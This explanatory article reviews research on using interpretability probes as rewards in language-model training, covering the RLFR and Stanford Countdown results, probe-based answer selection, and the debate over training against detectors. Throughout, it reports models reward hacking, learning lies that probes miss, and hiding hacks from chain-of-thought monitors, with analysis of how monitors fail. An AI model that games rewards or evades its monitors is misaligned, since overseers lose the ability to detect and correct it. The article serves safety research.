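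Two more limited uses of the probe did not lower first-answer accuracy. The first multiplied the probe's score by the checking program's, so a wrong answer could never earn more than 0.1. The second used the probe to select four of every eight responses for the update, while the program supplied the reward. Accuracy was 61.1% with the first method and 59.8% with the second, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both methods still need the checking program, so they don't help with tasks where the probe is the only signal available. The researchers also propose using the probe only as the baseline that training subtracts from the program's reward. This has the same limitation, and they have not yet tested it against ordinary training.

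### Why the results might differ

| | RLFR | Stanford experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 12 billion parameters | 0.5 billion |
| AUC of reward probe | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| What the probe reads | The attempted correction or retraction | One token, before the final answer |
| Source of the activations | Frozen starting model | Latest saved version of the model in training |
| Other checks in the reward | Readability, relevance, type of action | None |
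| KL coefficient | 0.02 | 0.001 |

The more accurate probe failed, so a probe's accuracy on the starting model's responses was a poor predictor of what would happen in training. Wong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their monitors for reward hacking.

The Stanford probe's most serious weakness may be its position. Unlike RLFR's reward probes, which read the text they grade, it reads the marker that ends the model's reasoning, before the model has written its final answer. Two responses with the same reasoning therefore get the same score, even if one ends in a correct equation and the other in a wrong one. The reward can encourage reasoning that usually comes before a correct answer, but it can't favour the correct answer itself.

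The Stanford report describes its scoring model as frozen, but the training code reloads it from the latest checkpoint in every round. Changes in the trained model's activations could therefore raise its reward, even though no gradient passed through the probe. Freezing the scoring model would have prevented this, but it would probably not have prevented the failure, because the probe would still have rewarded the surface feature in the text.

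RLFR's extra checks may have limited how much the model could game the probes through the text it wrote, because the judges could reject attempts that were unreadable, vague or off-topic, though they did not check the facts. The probes' training data may also have helped. Gemini had graded about 73% of the original model's corrections as failed attempts, so the correction probe was trained on hundreds of thousands of plausible but wrong corrections. Yeung and Ramaswamy suspect that their probe lacked such examples, and suggest training one on correct and incorrect solutions rewritten in the same style.

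The KL coefficients are also consistent with this, although they are not directly comparable across rewards and algorithms. The amount of training does not explain the difference, because RLFR ran for longer and with far larger batches.

Neither experiment changed one safeguard at a time, so it is unclear how much each one contributed. For now, RLFR's success is evidence for its whole combination of safeguards, not for the frozen copy in particular. The most useful tests would be to run RLFR with the reward probes on the live policy, and to repeat the Countdown runs with a frozen starting model and a probe that reads the finished answer.

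Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that a probe helps more when the policy has less "gradient access" to it. If this means that a probe should never supply the reward, RLFR is a counterexample. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that a probe can be very accurate on a model's current responses and still be a bad target for training.

### Choosing among answers instead

The same Countdown probe worked well when it was used only to select answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy sampled 16 responses to each problem and kept the one with the highest score, which raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Sampling only until a response scored above 0.95 took less computation, averaging 6.3 attempts, and gave 67.5% accuracy. When the model answered only the half of the problems where the probe was most confident, it was right 98% of the time. Selection also raised the accuracy of a model three times the size by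 8.6 points, but they did not test the probe as a reward at that size.

As with Papadatos and Freedman's sycophancy probe, selection did not change the model's weights, so all 16 responses came from the distribution on which the probe is known to be accurate.

Prasad and colleagues tested selecting from up to 256 attempts by the original Gemma model. The system takes a majority vote on whether to maintain, correct or retract, and keeps the highest-scoring attempt of the winning type. For comparison, they also had Gemma rate its own attempts in writing from 1 to 10.

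| Attempts per claim | False claims resolved, probes choose | False claims resolved, Gemma's ratings choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 32 | 31% | 22% |
| 256 | 34% | 22% |

The probes beat the written ratings even though both came from the same model, which suggests that Gemma's activations contain information about its errors that its written output doesn't convey well. There was no sign that the probes began to favour misleading attempts as the number of attempts grew. But even with 256 attempts, selecting by probe score resolved fewer false claims than the model trained on that score did with one attempt (52%).

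With majority voting, the original model also abandoned more of the true claims that the monitor wrongly flagged. It maintained 37% of them with one attempt but less than 1% with 256, because a vote nearly always goes to the model's most common choice. Selection alone can therefore make the system give in to nearly every false alarm, much as training did.

### Training a probe and an adapter together

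RLFR separates the probe from the policy by using a frozen copy of the model. In *Real-time detection of hallucinated entities in long-form generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), whose LongFact++ prompts RLFR uses, instead trained a hallucination probe jointly with an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. The two share a loss that falls when the probe labels claims correctly, so training rewards the adapter for making false claims easier to detect rather than for hiding them.

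The adapter also changes the activations the model uses to generate text, so it can alter the answers as well as the probe's accuracy. A developer can limit changes to the answers with a KL penalty towards the original model, or avoid them by running the adapted model only as a detector on text the original has written. The second option needs another pass through the model, so it loses much of the computational advantage that makes probes attractive.

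## The dispute over training on a model's internals

RLFR broke a rule that many people in AI safety take for granted, which is never to train a model on what an interpretability tool finds inside it. Interpretability tools are methods for working out what a model is computing, and probes are among the simplest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz turned this argument into a prohibition and gave the practice its nickname. He wrote that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the process that produced it or on any tool for analysing that process.

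### The argument and its premises

The argument against training on a detector is that every detector misses some lies, and with enough training the model will learn to tell those. The detector then shows nothing wrong, and the developer can no longer use it to find the problem.

Few people dispute that detectors miss things, and Cundy and Gleave's models did learn to tell the lies that a mediocre probe missed. It is less certain that models will always learn to exploit such misses during training. Mowshowitz himself thinks evasion is harder to learn than good behaviour. In his account, a model under light pressure avoids getting caught by not cheating, and learns to fool the monitor only under much heavier pressure. Some runs never reach that point, and most of Cundy and Gleave's models stayed honest when the detector was accurate.

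The argument also applies to every other reward, including human ratings, because every reward is an imperfect measure of what the developer wants. The alignment researcher John Wentworth accepts this conclusion. According to the forum post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), he considers training on human ratings a uniquely bad method because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both of the Wong studies on reward hacking, instead argues that all training towards good behaviour uses some proxy for it, and he sees no reason in principle to accept outputs as a proxy and forbid internals.

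The same post quotes a reply from Bronson Schoen, who thinks the rule's real purpose is to keep a detector in reserve. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the model's written reasoning and then its activations, but training on activations leaves no deeper level to check.

### Losing the check without hiding the behaviour

Mowshowitz's essay combines the claim that training against a detector produces hidden misbehaviour with the claim that the developer can no longer use the detector as a check. The detector can stop being useful even when the model does not misbehave. In one run by Wong and colleagues, the model never hacked, but the probe got much worse at catching known hacks.

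A good score also becomes weaker evidence once a developer has trained on it. Suppose 90% of honest models and 10% of dishonest ones pass a probe-based test, and a developer thinks a model has an even chance of being honest. If the model passes, that chance rises to 90%. But if training makes almost every model pass, honest or not, the chance stays at about 50%, and the developer can't tell from the score whether the training made the model honest.

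Matt MacDermott uses a similar calculation to argue that selecting models with a detector is much safer than training on it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises his example, in which only one in ten of a developer's training methods produces an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend. The detector passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make it pass. If the developer adds the detector to the loss, the models learn to pass it and the chance of alignment stays at 10%. If the developer instead trains without the detector and discards every model that fails, half of the models that pass are aligned.

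Selecting models this way is expensive because only 18% of the models in the example pass, so the developer has to train five or six to get one. Training on the test would also be the better choice if it produced an aligned model more than half the time. MacDermott rules this out in the example by assuming that the test is easy to fool, but RLFR suggests that some probes are not.

Selection also puts some pressure on the detector. Mowshowitz counts any use of a detector's results that affects a model, however indirectly, as pressure. He quotes OpenAI researchers, who warn that the common practice of fixing faulty training tasks that a monitor reveals could slightly favour hacks the monitor can't see. They had found no evidence of this.

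### Why an accurate probe may work at first

The forum writer williawa, in *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), agrees with Yudkowsky that training against a detector both makes a model more honest and makes its bad behavior harder to detect, but thinks the proportions of the two effects can differ enormously. Suppose a model writes 32 answers and an accurate probe flags 16 of them as hacks. Nearly all of the other 16 are honest, and only a few are hacks the probe missed. Reinforcement learning strengthens the behavior in the sampled answers that go unflagged, so it should mostly strengthen honesty.

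This is a good argument about the beginning of a run, but it can fail later. Suppose 15 of the unflagged answers are honest and one is a missed hack. Cundy and Gleave's rewards are −1 for a caught lie, 1 for the truth and 2 for a missed lie. The table uses these rewards and shows each answer's reward minus the group average, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In the later group, the caught hacks have disappeared, and honest answers still outnumber missed hacks 15 to 1.

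| | Caught hacks | Honest answers | Missed hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group, number of answers | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| Early group, push on each answer | −1.03 | 0.97 | 1.97 |
| Later group, number of answers | 0 | 30 | 2 |
| Later group, push on each answer | none | −0.06 | 0.94 |

In the early group, the honest answers together get about seven times as much upward push as the missed hack. In the later group, training makes honest answers slightly less likely and missed hacks more likely, even though the probe is as accurate as before. Whether this happens depends on the reward for a missed hack. If that reward were the same as for an honest answer, every answer in the later group would have the same reward, and training would not push any of them up or down.

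The Countdown experiment had a similar time course, though it used a different probe and reward. williawa's own evidence was the December 2025 experiment on reward hacking, whose result only partly held up in Wong and colleagues' larger study. williawa also accepts that the argument would probably fail against a superintelligent model that was working out how to defeat the probe.

In a reply to a comment, williawa ranks four ways of using a probe, starting with the least promising.

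| Design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The gradient passes through the probe | Frozen probes helped a little in one study, and updated probes helped much more |
| The probe reads the live model and supplies a reward or penalty | Results ranged from no hacking to complete failure |
| The probe reads a frozen copy | RLFR worked, with several other safeguards |
| The reward can't directly change the part of the model that the probe reads | A proposal |

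The argument for ranking this design last is that gradient descent can shift one direction in the activations far more easily than it can remove a complicated behaviour. The results with frozen probes fit that argument, but the results with updated probes suggest that the design might still work.

### A reward that can't rewrite what it reads

The last design in the ranking comes from Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that the plain version is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. He allows one exception, a future in which interpretability is thorough enough to detect any bad thought, but he considers this unlikely.

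The human brain is Byrnes's reason for not abandoning the idea altogether. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away and out of sight. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system responds to particular activity in a person's learned model of the world. If so, something like training on a probe has already evolved, and most people still feel compassion as they get older.

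He explains this by separating beliefs from desires. In his simplified account, the brain updates beliefs according to how well they predict what happens, and updates desires according to reward. A desire is roughly a linear function that scores a thought or plan. The reward depends on what a person believes, but it changes only their desires. The unpleasantness of believing that the friend is suffering therefore can't weaken that belief, at least not directly. In a language model, the same weights store whatever beliefs and desires the model has, and a reward can change all of those weights.

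Byrnes first wrote that this arrangement creates no gradient that directly undermines the detector. He added a correction on 13 February 2026, using the example of a system that already has two deceptive plans, one that triggers the probe and one that doesn't. Learning to predict the world doesn't train the system to prefer or invent the undetected plan. But if the system happens to carry out that plan, the reward will make it more likely to do so again. A plan that only partly avoids the probe could also earn a partial reward, and the system could improve on it step by step.

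The correction matters because lies that the probe misses spread this way in ordinary reinforcement learning, even when the probe reads a frozen copy. Byrnes's design removes the direct pressure on what the probe reads, but training can still select among existing behaviours. He still considers it much less obviously doomed than the plain version, because the reward can't directly create a deceptive plan that the system's beliefs don't already contain. He also admits that compassion is less reliable in people than this account might suggest.

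Nobody knows whether a language model could have such a separation. In the comments on his post, one reader suggests gradient routing, a method that lets chosen training signals update only chosen weights. Rewards from a probe would then update only the weights responsible for desires. The reader points out that such weights may not exist, and that forcing a model to have them might make it less capable.

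### How independent are the remaining checks?

Other defenders of the practice would let developers train on any proxy, including a probe, without requiring a new architecture, as long as they keep other measures for validation that don't fail in the same cases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, would also forbid training on anything remotely similar to those validation measures. Both positions depend on how independent the validation measures are of the proxy used in training.

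After a model is trained against a probe, its remaining lies will mostly be ones that the probe misses. A held-out probe's usefulness therefore depends on how many of those lies it catches, which its overall accuracy doesn't show. For example, suppose the two probes each catch 900 of 1,000 lies. If their misses are independent, the held-out probe catches 90 of the 100 lies that the training probe misses. If they mostly miss the same lies, it may catch only 10 of those 100. A developer can estimate this rate before training by testing the held-out probe only on lies that the training probe missed.

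Probes fitted to the same kind of data seem to miss many of the same things, as Hollinsworth and colleagues' original and refitted probes did. In Wong and colleagues' runs, evading one language-model judge also helped models evade others. Researchers have deliberately trained models to evade probes, and some of those models succeeded.

A held-out probe at an early layer might have avoided the drift that Wong and colleagues measured, because the drift was absent there. But the hacking came before the drift, and it began with answers that the probe already missed. A probe at another layer would catch those answers only if that layer represents them more clearly.

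Nanda replies to Schoen that "internals" covers many tools, which may not all fail together. If linear probes stop working, non-linear probes, probes for a different concept, or activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) may still work. This is reasonable, but he presents it as a possibility and says that all of these tools may prove fragile.

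He is more worried about periodically refitting the training probe, because this could leave the model with no representation that a later probe could read. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* gives some evidence against this. It trained a model against updated probes to make it more honest, and new probes still worked on that model. Its comparison of updated and frozen probes also counts against Mowshowitz's view that updating a monitor makes essentially no difference.

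Behavioural tests are more independent if they rely on facts that the detector doesn't use. Because the conversation contained the truth, GPT-4o could find lies that Cundy and Gleave's probe missed. Developers can also spoil these tests by training on them. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns about training on honeypots, which are staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave. The model may become better at noticing that it is in a test, which would make its good behaviour there weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

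One experiment suggests that different kinds of monitor can be difficult to evade at the same time. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Anthropic trained a model to hide backdoors in code while avoiding monitors. When one monitor read the model's output and another read its reasoning, the model could not use reasoning to succeed more often without alerting the reasoning monitor. Neither monitor was a probe. A direct test for probes would train a model against one detector and measure how well each of the others finds the remaining bad behaviour.

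### Penalties on written reasoning

Much of the evidence that made people wary of training on a model's internal processes comes from studies of text that models write. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes experiments in which Baker and colleagues had a second language model check this reasoning for signs of reward hacking. On coding tasks, this monitor caught far more reward hacking than one given only the model's actions.

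Baker and colleagues then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. A little training this way produced a more capable model that hacked no more than one trained without the penalty. After more training, the model still hacked, but its reasoning no longer revealed it. In a simpler task with one obvious hack, the penalised model cheated less than an unpenalised one, but it still cheated often and the monitor didn't detect it. OpenAI concluded that the penalty had not stopped most of the misbehaviour and advised developers not to put strong pressure on the chain of thought.

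The result may overstate the danger for other monitors. Josh Levy, whose objection appears in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, points out that the monitor in the penalty experiments received only the model's reasoning, not its actions. The model could therefore avoid the penalty by changing only what it wrote in its reasoning. If the monitor had also received the actions, solving the task honestly might have been easier than hiding the hack in both. Baker and colleagues left the actions out to isolate the effect on the reasoning.

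Kaufmann and colleagues, in work that the same post quotes, offer a more general explanation. They divide the reward into one part that depends on the reasoning and another that depends on the final output. They predict that the reasoning will become less informative when the two parts conflict, stay the same when they are unrelated, and become more informative when they favour the same thing. In their experiments, conflicting rewards did make the reasoning less informative, and models had difficulty optimising them. The same explanation fits the table of hacks above, where the task reward rewards hacking while the probe penalises it. A developer who closes the loophole removes the conflict.

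There are two good reasons to think that training on a probe is less dangerous than training on the chain of thought. First, a developer can fit many probes, at different layers and on different data, and keep some of them out of training. But if a penalty on written reasoning moves the planning into the activations, no monitor that reads the text can recover it. Second, people can read a chain of thought directly but need a tool to read activations, so losing one probe does less harm than losing readable reasoning. The chain of thought is unusually valuable for safety because current models can't do much step-by-step planning without writing it down.

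The main reason to think the opposite is Schoen's point that there is nothing further back to check. A penalty based on a probe can also change what the model writes, including its reasoning, so the developer may damage both probes and chain-of-thought monitoring. None of the experiments described so far trained the same model on the same task with a probe in one run and a chain-of-thought monitor in another, then compared the effects on the remaining checks. Until someone does that, the argument for probes rests mostly on how easily a developer can make new ones, which depends on having labelled examples of the remaining misbehaviour.

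Keeping a monitor out of training also doesn't guarantee that it works. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who proposed the version of relaxed adversarial training described earlier, says that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could choose not to reveal its deception in its reasoning. A probe might catch such a model, which is one of the main reasons people want to keep probes in reserve.

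### What developers say they do

Developers have mostly made commitments about the chain of thought. In its paper on deliberative alignment, a method for teaching models to reason about safety rules, OpenAI said that the judge used in reinforcement learning does not see the chain of thought. Sam Bowman of Anthropic has said something similar about his company's training. In September 2026, OpenAI again said, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

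These commitments still allow some training on reasoning. Deliberative alignment begins with supervised fine-tuning on examples that include a chain of thought, so the model learns what its reasoning should look like. Schoen objects that OpenAI did this without showing that the reasoning stays informative. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that this is less concerning because the examples give the model little opportunity to learn hidden reasoning.

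Companies have also broken their own rules by accident. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, criticised Anthropic for repeatedly training against the chain of thought by mistake. It argued that a developer can easily optimise against a signal it meant to keep out of training, and then be seriously misled by its own evaluations. OpenAI found a similar accident in its own reinforcement learning and published an analysis of the consequences, which included evidence that the training had not damaged its ability to monitor the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with that analysis.

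A company could keep all of these commitments and still use probe scores as a reward. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, from April 2026, says developers do little or no training against detectors that read activations, but this is an outsider's impression, not a disclosure. Nanda's explanation is that nobody has bothered. He also says researchers have not yet shown that internals matter for much beyond probes that catch misuse.

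Goodfire openly wants to change this. It describes its programme, "intentional design", as a long-term aim that isn't tied to any one technique. The company wants to break a model into parts that people can understand, work out what each piece of training data would teach the model, and intervene before the model learns the wrong thing. Using probes as rewards is only one way to do this. Critics reply that people understand only some of the parts, so training could move the unwanted behaviour into the parts they don't understand.

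Schoen doubts that developers would wait for an answer. He expects them to adopt any technique that seems to solve reward hacking unless someone has already shown that it hides the problem, and he thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda replies that other researchers could easily run the necessary tests, and that finding out how dangerous the practice is should be a high priority. He adds that evidence of hidden misbehaviour alone would not persuade developers, and that researchers would also have to show either that the technique had failed at its purpose or that it had broken a tool developers needed.
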